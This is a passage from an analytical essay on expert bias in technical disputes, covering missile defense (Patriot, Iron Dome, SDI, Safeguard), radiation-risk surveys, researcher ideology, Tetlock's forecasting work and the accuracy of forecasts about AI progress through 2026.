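Israel first used Iron Dome in combat in April 2011. Its radar predicts where a short-range rocket will land, and the battery fires only if the rocket is heading for a populated area. Israel reported stopping 84 percent of the threatening rockets in November 2012 and about 90 percent in the summer of 2014. Postol estimated the 2012 rate at 5 percent or less, and in July 2014 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the rate had not noticeably improved.

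Postol again worked from amateur and news videos. In 1991 the falling Scuds often glowed, so viewers could see whether they continued after the flash. Iron Dome's targets were small and their engines had burned out, so the videos mostly showed the interceptors' smoke trails. An Iron Dome interceptor explodes beside the incoming rocket and throws out fragments, and the rocket's warhead is in its nose. Postol calculated that the fragments had a fair chance of hitting the warhead only if the interceptor approached nearly head-on. Most of the trails he saw curved in from the side or from behind, so he counted those attempts as failures.

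His conclusion therefore depended on how the interceptor's fuse and warhead worked, which its makers kept secret. If the fuse could time the warhead's explosion better than he assumed, an approach from the side could succeed. Richard Lloyd, an engineer who had designed warheads, supported his analysis, but neither had the interceptor's design or its test data.

Damage on the ground is a better check. In 2014 Israel counted 735 interceptions and about 225 rockets that landed in built-up areas. If Iron Dome had stopped only 5 percent of the rockets it engaged, about 700 of the claimed interceptions would have been failures, and built-up areas would have been hit by about four times as many rockets as Israel counted. Israel's military censors restrict reports of where rockets land, but they could hardly have hidden 700 of them from the people who lived there. Some interceptors may have broken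 up a rocket without destroying its warhead, which Israel would count as a success and Postol would count as a failure.

Michael Armstrong, a Canadian researcher in business statistics, made an independent estimate in 2018 by comparing the casualties and property damage that rockets caused in several conflicts, some from before Iron Dome existed. Postol had argued that sirens and shelters explained why so few Israelis died. They could explain the low number of deaths, but they don't protect houses, so property damage helps to separate their effect from Iron Dome's. Armstrong estimated that Iron Dome had stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets in 2014 but fewer than 32 percent in 2012. On these figures, Israel exaggerated the system's success in both years, very badly in 2012, and Postol's estimate for 2014 was much too low.

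Combat since October 2023 has made his estimate even harder to defend. The Israeli military counted more than 12,000 rockets, missiles and drones fired from Lebanon in the following year, about three times as many as in the 2006 war, when Israel had no Iron Dome. They killed fewer civilians, partly because Israel had moved about 60,000 people away from the border. But Hamas fired several thousand rockets within hours on October 7, 2023, more than Iron Dome's batteries could handle, and a year later a Hezbollah drone got through and killed four soldiers at a base near Binyamina.

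Postol was largely right about Patriot in 1991 but largely wrong about Iron Dome in 2014, so his earlier record could have misled anyone who relied on it. He was more reliable when he could see the result than when he had to infer it from assumptions about a design he had not seen. The Israeli figures also deserved some doubt, because the people who published them ran the system and decided which rockets counted as threats.

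### Separating the tester from the sponsor

Lin recommends that sponsors state at the start the period over which they expect the technology to deliver, and that program managers have enough technical training to question optimistic estimates. He wants the government to release money in stages, decide whether to continue based on measured progress, and bring in early on both independent reviewers and teams who try to defeat the system. He also wants military units to try out more new equipment themselves, and estimates that such local projects get less than 1 percent of a $384 billion budget for procurement and research.

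Stopping points would probably have helped most with the rail gun, since barrel wear is easy to measure. They would have helped less with the X-ray laser, because its measurements were wrong for a time. The quality of independent review depends on what the reviewers can see and whose standard they use. In 1988 GAO had access to secret files but still judged Teller against his own laboratory's statements. Postol reached a better answer than the Army in 1991 without such access.

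Congress tried to solve part of this problem in 1983 by creating an office to oversee the testing of major weapons. Its director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, not the military services. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, saying he was removing redundant work. According to press reports at the time, the office had recently decided to oversee testing of Golden Dome.

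## How experts' politics and employers relate to their technical judgments

Jastrow charged that the errors made by critics of Reagan's missile shield all favored the critics' side, and Lin has made a similar charge against managers of weapons programs. Both relied on cases they had picked themselves. To measure bias, researchers have to ask many experts the same question and record their politics and employers, or give the same data to experts who disagree about policy. A few have tried, and one of the early attempts concerned the shield.

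### A random sample of physicists

The UCS, which was campaigning against SDI, hired the polling firm Hart Research to survey physicists about the program. The firm chose physicists at random from the American Physical Society's 1985 directory and interviewed 549 of them by telephone for about 25 minutes each. The UCS released the results in March 1986, and Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported them that June.

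The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 percent to 29, but their technical judgments varied with what the defense had to protect. Two-thirds thought SDI was unlikely to be able to defend the whole country's population, though more thought it likely than unlikely that a missile defense could protect hardened targets such as silos. They opposed deploying a system by 62 percent to 23 and favored basic laboratory research on missile defense by 77 percent to 21.

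The UCS had a stake in the result, and a sponsor can influence a poll through the wording of its questions. But the UCS did not choose who answered, and a sample of 549 has a margin of error of about four points. It also published answers that didn't suit its campaign. A year earlier, its newspaper advertisement had said there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that Star Wars would work, a much stronger claim than the physicists made to the pollsters.

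Physics Today argued that blind hostility to Reagan could not explain the opposition to SDI. Only 28 percent of the sample called themselves Republicans, but 47 percent approved of his general performance and 50 percent disapproved. These totals don't prove the point, because most of the 54 percent who opposed SDI could also have disapproved of Reagan.

A question about countermeasures gives better evidence. By 83 percent to 11, the physicists agreed that the Soviet Union could develop effective countermeasures even if the United States built a system that worked against existing weapons. Only 53 percent of the sample did not approve of Reagan, so even if all of them agreed, the other 30 percent must have approved of him. That means at least about 64 percent of the physicists who approved of Reagan thought the Soviet Union could counter such a system. Dislike of the president cannot explain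 their answer, though some may have disliked this particular policy.

Opposition was strongest among physicists who said they knew the most about SDI. Learning more about the program may have made them doubt it would work, but physicists who already disliked it may also have read more about it. The pollsters also relied on the physicists' own estimates of their knowledge.

The public was more hopeful than physicists. In a January 1985 CBS News/New York Times poll, 62 percent of Americans said a Star Wars system could work and 23 percent said it could not. The question did not say what the system had to do, so part of the gap may reflect different standards of success.

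### The Academy poll

In the same spring, William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, polled the National Academy of Sciences, whose members elect one another for distinguished research. He reported majorities of more than 20 to 1 against the idea that SDI would provide an effective shield. Overall, 461 members opposed the program and 20 supported it.

The poll is weak evidence of what the Academy thought, because members who favored SDI had little reason to reply. Shurcliff (1986) began his covering letter by telling members that the program seemed to him "doomed to failure". He said he would publicize the results, recalled that a similar survey had helped him to stop the American supersonic airliner, and asked members to sign their answers.

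The questions were slanted too. The first was about an attack by several thousand warheads, possibly on a stormy night with tens of thousands of new and sophisticated decoys. Another was whether SDI would prevent an enemy from delivering bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them ashore in lobster boats. Nobody had proposed SDI as a defense against smuggling, so even its strongest supporters could have answered no.

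Shurcliff wrote to all 1,505 Academy members who lived in the United States, and 530 replied. The share of these members who opposed SDI could have been anywhere from 31 percent, if everyone who did not reply favored it or was neutral, to 95 percent, if they all opposed it. The true figure was probably well above 31 percent, given how the random sample of physicists had answered, but the poll alone can't narrow the range.

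### Who would take the money

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed a pledge to do no SDI research. The pledge started at Cornell and the University of Illinois, and according to its organizers, majorities in 59 physics departments had signed.

Scientists in industry and government laboratories wrote a separate letter to Congress that did not ask anyone to refuse money. Laboratory staff have little control over where their funding comes from, so for some of them, pledging to refuse it would have amounted to promising to resign. The letter, sponsored by Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986), called Reagan's goal "not feasible in the foreseeable future". It also warned that partial defenses would escalate the arms race and that SDI would take scientists away from the civilian economy. Nobody can tell from a signature which of these claims the signer believed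 or had the knowledge to judge. The 14 sponsors included a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos and the inventor of the programming language Fortran, but also two biochemists.

Supporters of SDI also organized. Frederick Seitz, who later attacked the Physical Society's study of beam weapons, became acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. About 90 scientists joined, roughly half of them physicists. Like their opponents, they mixed technical and moral judgments. They told a Senate subcommittee that it was unscientific to oppose SDI so early in its development, and said in the same statement that defending people from nuclear attack made "good moral sense".

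At his confirmation hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, who became undersecretary of defense, said he was not interested in giving research money to anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims, even for basic research".

These choices would have changed what each group of experts appeared to believe even if nobody changed their mind. Of 100 physicists with the opinions in the survey, 54 would oppose SDI, 29 would support it and 17 would be undecided. If all the opponents refused the money, 29 of the remaining 46, or 63 percent, would be supporters. A program manager could then truthfully report that most physicists available to the program support it. The physicists who refused would all oppose SDI, but they would not see the program's classified data.

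Physicists' views of SDI did not fully determine whether they took its money, and many who took it may have had doubts. In 1985 MIT's president, Paul Gray, complained that SDI officials were using research grants to obtain an implied endorsement from universities, and said that MIT's participation should not count as one. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the program's director, pointed out that only a small percentage of scientists and engineers had signed the petitions against SDI, but this doesn't show that the others supported it.

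A government that sorts experts into supporters and opponents also misses those who have not made up their minds. According to *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*, the UCS had signed up 54 Nobel laureates against SDI by mid-1985. Arno Penzias, a physics laureate at Bell Laboratories, refused to sign. He called the statement "more polemic than science" and said that a scientist should wait for the data.

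### Did the opponents skew their assumptions?

*The scientists' opposition to SDI*, a study from the University of Southern California, made the strongest academic charge against the critics. It traced their opposition to a theory of arms control that many American scientists had adopted long before Reagan's speech. The theory holds that peace depends on neither side being able to protect itself from the other, so a missile defense is dangerous. The study then examined the tactics of three scientists, along with other experts' criticisms of the three scientists' technical work. It concluded that the opponents had used "pessimistic and unrealistic assumptions" to skew their analysis.

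The study is right that Bethe and Garwin had opposed missile defense since the 1960s and that the UCS panel overestimated the number of laser satellites needed. But its subtitle, *How political views affect technical analysis*, claims that the politics caused the pessimism, and the evidence fits the reverse equally well. A physicist who concludes that cheap decoys will defeat any interceptor has a good reason to prefer treaties. Bethe and Garwin's technical doubts were about as old as their policy views, so the dates don't show which caused the other.

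The study also covers only three opponents of SDI, who led a political campaign and cannot represent all the scientists who doubted it. It does not check supporters' work in the same way, so it cannot show that politics skewed the opponents' work in particular. Jastrow, a supporter, made mistakes that favored the defense. Most of the published criticism of the opponents' numbers also came from people with a stake of their own, such as Jastrow and scientists at the laboratories doing SDI research.

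A better test would use a case where political alignment and some other influence predict different behavior. Slayton describes one in *Arguments that Count*, a history of missile defense from 1949 to 2012. In the 1950s scientists realized that only high-speed computers could keep up with an ICBM. But the government's senior advisers had no method for analyzing the risks of complex software, so they assessed what physics could measure, which was the performance of radars and missiles. According to Slayton, advisers could analyze software failure with authority only decades later, after computing had become an established science.

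Opponents of missile defense could have argued from the difficulty of software as early as 1969, when the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider warned about it in a book published by opponents of Safeguard. But radars and decoys dominated the physicists' case until the 1980s. Slayton's explanation accounts for this delay, but motivated reasoning does not, because opponents looking for any argument that would hurt missile defense would have used the software argument much earlier.

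An expert's training seems to affect which problems they examine more than which side they take. In a book review, Cimbala (2014) noted that physicists disagreed among themselves on whether a reliable missile defense was feasible or desirable, as did computer scientists. The computer scientists McCarthy and Parnas, for example, drew opposite conclusions about SDI's software. The members of a panel drawn from one profession can therefore all overlook the same risk, even if the panel is politically balanced.

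### The inquiry of 1971

One professional society tried to judge experts' conduct in the 1969 dispute over whether the Senate should fund the Safeguard missile defense system. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who supported Safeguard, calculated that a Soviet attack in the mid-1970s could leave about 5 percent of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles intact in their silos, or about 50 missiles. George Rathjens of MIT, who opposed it, put the figure at 25 percent, or 250 missiles. The Senate approved Safeguard that August by a single vote.

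Wohlstetter then complained about his opponents' professional conduct to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members apply mathematics to practical decisions. In 1971, the society's committee praised Wohlstetter's calculation, found errors and bias in Rathjens's, and faulted six opponents of Safeguard in all. Five of the council's 12 members objected to the society investigating individuals at all.

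The chemist Paul Doty, who had long worked for arms control, published the fullest criticism in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972). He accepted that Rathjens had made some small errors, but objected that the committee had chosen the question on which Safeguard's supporters were strongest. Supporters had mostly argued that Minuteman was in danger, while opponents had mostly argued that Safeguard would not protect it even if it was, an argument the committee hardly examined. Doty also pointed out that the assumed attack of about 500 large Soviet missiles made the best possible case for Safeguard. Plenty of Minutemen would survive a much smaller attack even without a defense, and a larger one would overwhelm the defense.

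Doty also accused the committee of a double standard about what the Soviet Union could do. Wohlstetter had assumed that it could retarget missiles within seconds to replace any that failed. The committee accepted this assumption because he had not claimed that either country could do it yet, and it spent nine pages explaining how retargeting might be done. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, doubted that the Soviet Union could explode warheads over the Minuteman fields to keep the missiles in their silos while it attacked the American bombers. The committee replied that he would have to consider every reasonable version of this tactic and show that none would work.

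This exchange weakens the charge that pessimistic assumptions were a habit of missile defense's opponents. In 1969 a supporter of missile defense assumed the Soviets were highly skilled because that made American missiles look vulnerable, and in the 1980s opponents assumed the same because it made the American shield look useless. An expert who assumes a brilliant enemy may be biased in either direction or may just be cautious. It is more suspicious when the same expert assumes a brilliant enemy in one calculation and a clumsy one in another, and each assumption helps the expert's side.

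Reactions to the inquiry followed the same division. Doty wrote that, among the people he knew with detailed knowledge of the subject, all but one of the system's supporters favored the report, and all of the system's opponents were critical of it. People with experience in other policy fields who had read the report carefully but did not know the subject thought it made a strong case against the scientists it criticized. Readers can check whether an inquiry's reasoning is sound much more easily than whether it left out the main issue.

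The society's journal printed 19 letters about the report. In *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), the director of an association of mathematical societies praised the society's courage. Douglas Brooks called the attack on outsiders disgraceful and thought the committee had lost sight of why anyone was counting surviving missiles. The society's vice president, Leslie Edie, replied that astronomers may properly criticize bad astronomy by non-astronomers. Doty had written that none of the six thought of himself as doing operations research, but the journal's editor found that Rathjens had listed operations analysis as a specialty in a directory of scientists.

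The committee was probably right about the arithmetic, and an outside check on experts' calculations is useful. But its choice of question determined which side would look careless, and a fair inquiry would also have checked the claims of Safeguard's supporters about whether the system could do its job. Doty thought no neutral experts were left by 1969. He suggested that congressional committees hire a small, balanced group of technical consultants before a dispute became heated, on condition that the consultants stay out of the public argument.

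### Employers, fields and the danger of radiation

Surveys can separate the influence of employers from that of professional training better than inquiries can. In *Politics and Scientific Expertise*, Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists perceived greater risks from nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did.

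Another survey compared two groups with opposite reputations on nuclear questions: members of the UCS and technical staff at four of the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Sandia. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) analyzes the answers of respondents with a master's degree or doctorate. Sandia paid for the survey, and the UCS helped carry it out.

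The question was how dangerous small doses of radiation are. Under the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. Under the linear model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. Under the supralinear model, small doses do more harm than the linear model predicts. The choice of model matters greatly to the nuclear industry and the laboratories because stricter standards make cleaning up old weapons sites and storing waste more expensive. Barke and colleagues put the possible difference in cost at more than a trillion dollars.

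| Answer | Laboratory staff (872) | UCS members (865) |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold model is most likely correct | 70.2% | 47.7% |
| The linear model should set safety standards | 43.2% | 36.2% |
| The supralinear model should set safety standards | Less common than the linear model | 35.7% |
| Safety standards should assume more danger than the respondent thinks likely | 53.1% | 50.2% |

The laboratory staff were 22.5 percentage points more likely than the UCS members to choose the model that suits the laboratories. This is one of the clearest measured gaps between experts on opposite sides of a technical question, but it does not show that their employers caused the difference. People who think radiation is less dangerous may be more willing to work at a nuclear laboratory, and people who fear it may be more likely to join the UCS. The groups also had different training. Engineers made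 up 47 percent of the laboratory staff, while 29 percent of the UCS members were life scientists, the group that Barke and Jenkins-Smith had found most worried about nuclear risks.

The two groups were also more alike than their reputations suggest. Almost half of the UCS members chose the model most favorable to nuclear power. About half of each group wanted safety standards stricter than their own reading of the science implied, and fewer than 1 percent wanted looser ones. The groups' biggest disagreement was about the facts rather than how cautious to be.

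Barke and colleagues then tried to predict which experts would recommend this extra caution. Egalitarian views and opinions on whether society may impose risks on people without their consent helped predict it, but an expert's position on the liberal-conservative scale did not. All the characteristics together explained only about 17 percent of the variation.

The survey can't show which group judged the evidence better. In 2005 a National Academies committee concluded that the evidence for the linear model had grown stronger, although the effects of very small doses remained uncertain. More than ten years earlier, the threshold model had been the most popular answer in both groups. If the committee was right, the laboratory staff were further from the truth, but the UCS members who chose the threshold model made the same mistake, and most of them had no employer to please.

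The same survey also included 1,301 members of the public. Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke reported in *Public perspectives of nuclear weapons in the post-cold war environment* that majorities of the public, the UCS members and the laboratory staff all thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war, proliferation and nuclear terrorism more likely. Experts with opposing politics and different employers may still agree about a danger.

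### Giving the same data to people who disagree

Unlike a survey of opinions that experts have already formed, an experiment can follow them as they work. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. The teams' answers ranged from a large negative effect to a large positive one, and the choices they made in their statistical tests explained very little of the difference.

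The organizers had also asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or looser. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used those answers to sort 71 of the teams by political view and compared their 1,253 estimates. Teams that favored immigration tended to find that it increased support for social programs, while teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The gap was as large as that between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all the estimates.

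They also found that five decisions about method together accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Each team had to decide, for example, whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to combine the survey's questions into one score. Each choice may be reasonable, so a reader of one team's paper would see nothing wrong. Other researchers, who rated descriptions of the methods without seeing the results, gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views.

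If this is right, it helps explain how honest experts on Reagan's missile shield reached such different totals from the same physics, since they also had to choose their assumptions. The new paper contradicts Breznau's own 2022 conclusion that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas, a Harvard economist, has long been a prominent voice in the immigration debate.

But the finding may not be sound. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but showed that the result depended on leaving out four teams. Borjas and Breznau had adjusted for each team's mix of academic disciplines, and these four teams' mixes were so unusual that the adjustment effectively removed their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding to include them,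 the effect was no longer statistically significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied making any coding error and stood by their conclusion.

The adjustment matters because the raw gap between the two camps was small, at 0.033 on the study's scale, and adjusting raised it to 0.085. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that sides with the critics, Auspurg and Brüderl tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in only three, all close to the original. Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions and found an effect in 88 percent. The two sides chose different sets of versions to try, so the estimate of this bias also depends on the analysts' choices. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration, too few to settle the question.

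Experiments on how researchers judge other people's work give firmer evidence, because the experimenter can assign the conclusion at random. Borjas and Breznau describe one in which psychologists reviewed a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. The two versions of the manuscript differed only in whether they described the activists as psychologically healthier or less healthy than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave higher ratings to the version with healthier activists. A later experiment with Norwegian researchers found a similar preference for left-liberal conclusions. These experiments show motivated reasoning under controlled conditions, but they tested social scientists reading a short paper, and weapons experts arguing over physics may have less room to disagree.

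### Whether one side forecasts better

Bias would matter most to a government if it made one side's predictions worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years testing this on political and economic events. According to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he gave experts three possible outcomes for each event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and asked how likely each was. He then checked whether outcomes they had given a 10 percent chance happened about 10 percent of the time, and whether they had given high odds to what did happen.

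The experts Tetlock studied averaged 12 years of experience, and most had doctorates. Their forecasts were barely better than giving every outcome an equal chance, though much better than those of undergraduates. In a book excerpt that Barnes & Noble published, Tetlock wrote that the good and bad forecasters did not divide between left and right. Style of thinking mattered more: "foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories, beat "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes changed their forecasts by about 59 percent of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he called overconfidence his main finding.

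Politics could still bias forecasts in a way that is consistent with his result. If hawks overestimate the chance of war by 20 percentage points and doves underestimate it by 20, both will score about equally badly over many years. Both groups would then be biased, but neither group's record would justify trusting it more than the other.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when averaged. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 percent of individual hedgehogs, probably because they held such different big ideas. Averaging works less well after experts have sorted themselves by their views. A survey of only the scientists who took SDI money, or only those who pledged to refuse it, would have missed most of the opposing errors. Tetlock's experts were also forecasting elections and economies, where nobody was testing a device, so it is still unclear whether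 hedgehogs do as badly on engineering questions.

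## Claims about what AI can and cannot do

Disputes about AI resemble disputes about weapons more than Tetlock's political questions did, because experts with a stake disagree about what a machine will be able to do. They are also settled sooner, often within a year or two, and since 2022 forecasters have given probabilities for many of the questions. Governments had to judge AI long before anyone recorded such forecasts. Two of the best-known early judgments, one pessimistic and one optimistic, arose from arguments over money.

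### Lighthill and the Strategic Computing Program

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research, was receiving more and more requests for AI funding. Researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who had never worked in AI, to survey the field. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill described the survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

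He approved of programs for specific practical jobs and of computer models of the brain. He condemned the work in between, on robots and general problem-solving programs, whose goal seemed to him "as remote as ever". His main argument was based on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its task gets bigger. A program that chooses among ten options at each of ten steps faces ten billion sequences, and a computer 100 times faster can look only two steps further in the same time.

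Later progress contradicted some of Lighthill's judgments. He considered handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks and post offices had machines that read handwritten checks and addresses. He found the results in chess discouraging because masters easily beat the programs, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue won largely by the methods Lighthill had described, calculating fast and scoring positions with human chess knowledge. He also noted that nobody then considered learning programs suitable for chess. In 2017 a program that had learned only by playing against itself beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

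Lighthill was more accurate when he gave a date. He reported a general view that nobody would build a broad system able to learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the 20th century, and nobody did. Scientists had written to tell him that all-purpose machine intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might surpass people by 2000. Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so he never claimed general AI was impossible, but British academics lost confidence in the field for almost a decade.

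The council had wanted an unbiased outsider, but Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers in *What is science for?* to show that it had given him a preliminary steer. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which helps explain why he disliked the most general work. Bushell (2025) writes in *Brain boxes* that the council also worried about the cost of American computers.

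The experts who replied had stakes too. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, rejected Lighthill's verdict and asked for more money. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had joined the same department, sided with Lighthill. This was not clearly against his own interest, even though his university stood to lose, because the department was already quarreling over computers and administration, and he had always valued AI as a tool for studying the mind rather than for its own sake. He left for Sussex in 1974, by which time public money for basic AI research in Britain was shrinking.

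Ten years after Lighthill's report, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, promised much of what he had doubted. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) describes DARPA's Strategic Computing Program, which spent more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. The program was supposed to produce a driverless military vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system to help commanders manage battles. DARPA won support partly by pointing to a Japanese program with similar aims. Congress made the money conditional on concrete objectives and milestones, so the agency rewrote its plan within months to put military applications first.

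The plan depended on expert systems, programs that apply rules written down from human experts. According to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of a 2002 history of the program, existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second, and DARPA promised 30,000 rules at 12,000 per second. An earlier medical system had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, and at that rate 30,000 would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. Computers became fast enough, but the rule-writing never scaled up. Lighthill had already observed that programs succeeded only when they contained a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem.

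The program did produce useful work on speech recognition and parallel computing. Its driverless vehicles were slow and easily confused, but *ARPA and SCI* treats them as ancestors of Waymo's taxis. DARPA's director later said that a logistics program from the same effort, used in the 1991 Gulf War, had repaid 30 years of AI spending within months, though that is a sponsor's estimate. The historians also asked DARPA staff for any program document they could take at face value. The staff could not think of one and said that every document distorted reality in pursuit of some greater good, an admission of strategic misrepresentation that sponsors rarely make so openly, even afterwards.

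### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the chance each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

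| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters gave the olympiad result a 2.3 percent chance. Such events happen about once in 43 times, so this miss alone would not prove them careless. But they underestimated all four results. The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the misses are closer to one large error about the pace of AI than to four independent errors.

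The specialists' forecasts about AI were more accurate than the superforecasters', but perhaps only because the specialists were more optimistic about their own subjects. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, the specialists more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Across all the questions that had come due, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Neither was more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, which favored the rule.

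Forecasters' accuracy was also unrelated to how likely they thought a global catastrophe was, so a government can't judge someone's short-term predictions by how alarmed they are about AI.

### How quickly the denials aged

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regular surveys of a panel of computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy experts and superforecasters. An early survey asked about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. Only 23 percent of the experts, and 6 percent of the public, expected AI to saturate it by the end of 2030. It is unclear from the Institute's summary which difficulty tier the question covered, but AI progressed quickly even on the hardest one. The best score on that tier was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's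 GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

Benchmark scores can overstate ability if a model has seen the answers. Epoch did not at first disclose that OpenAI had paid for the original FrontierMath problems and had access to most of them. Open problems avoid this doubt because nobody has an answer to leak. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians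 confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

Both problems are on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list of seven Millennium Prize Problems. In 2025 the panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the seven by 2040, and the most doubtful quarter gave 30 percent or less. The median expert was right that this was more likely than not, but it happened 14 years before the deadline. Fye and colleagues found that older forecasts were also more accurate about whether something would happen than about when. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, so such a surprise helps his case, but his interest doesn't change the fact that the proof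 exists.

Forecasts about programming failed almost as fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult coding problems, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

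Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for that year were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, close on two other benchmarks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Some forecasters who missed on Cybench had reasoned that the test looked hard instead of extending the trend in its scores. These forecasts covered only about a year, and the people who did worst at forecasting AI had generally looked further ahead.

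Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 about how much AI will change society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, which left the two groups almost level. The superforecasters, who are generalists and had been more doubtful than the experts in 2022, now expected AI to master eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

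Forecasts of human-level AI have moved less than they seem to have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers fell from 2061 to 2047, but leaves open whether this reflects real learning or an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away. The 2047 date came from a 2023 survey, so it was 24 years off. In spring 2026, the median answer from an expert panel was 2050, again 24 years off. The two surveys used different definitions and asked different people, so the match may be a coincidence.

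The panel's question also asked when most of its own members would agree that such AI exists, which is not quite the same as when it will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had already corrected its launch report, *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic who writes as titotal showed that the report had misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind.

### High scores and ordinary work

Leaders of AI companies have often erred in the other direction, by predicting advances too soon. In December 2024 Elon Musk called it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts that as a miss, along with predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90 percent of code in 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that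 year. Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, only the one about olympiad gold came true. Five predictions chosen for being high-profile can't show how often AI leaders are wrong, and some of these were early more than mistaken, since by October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind.

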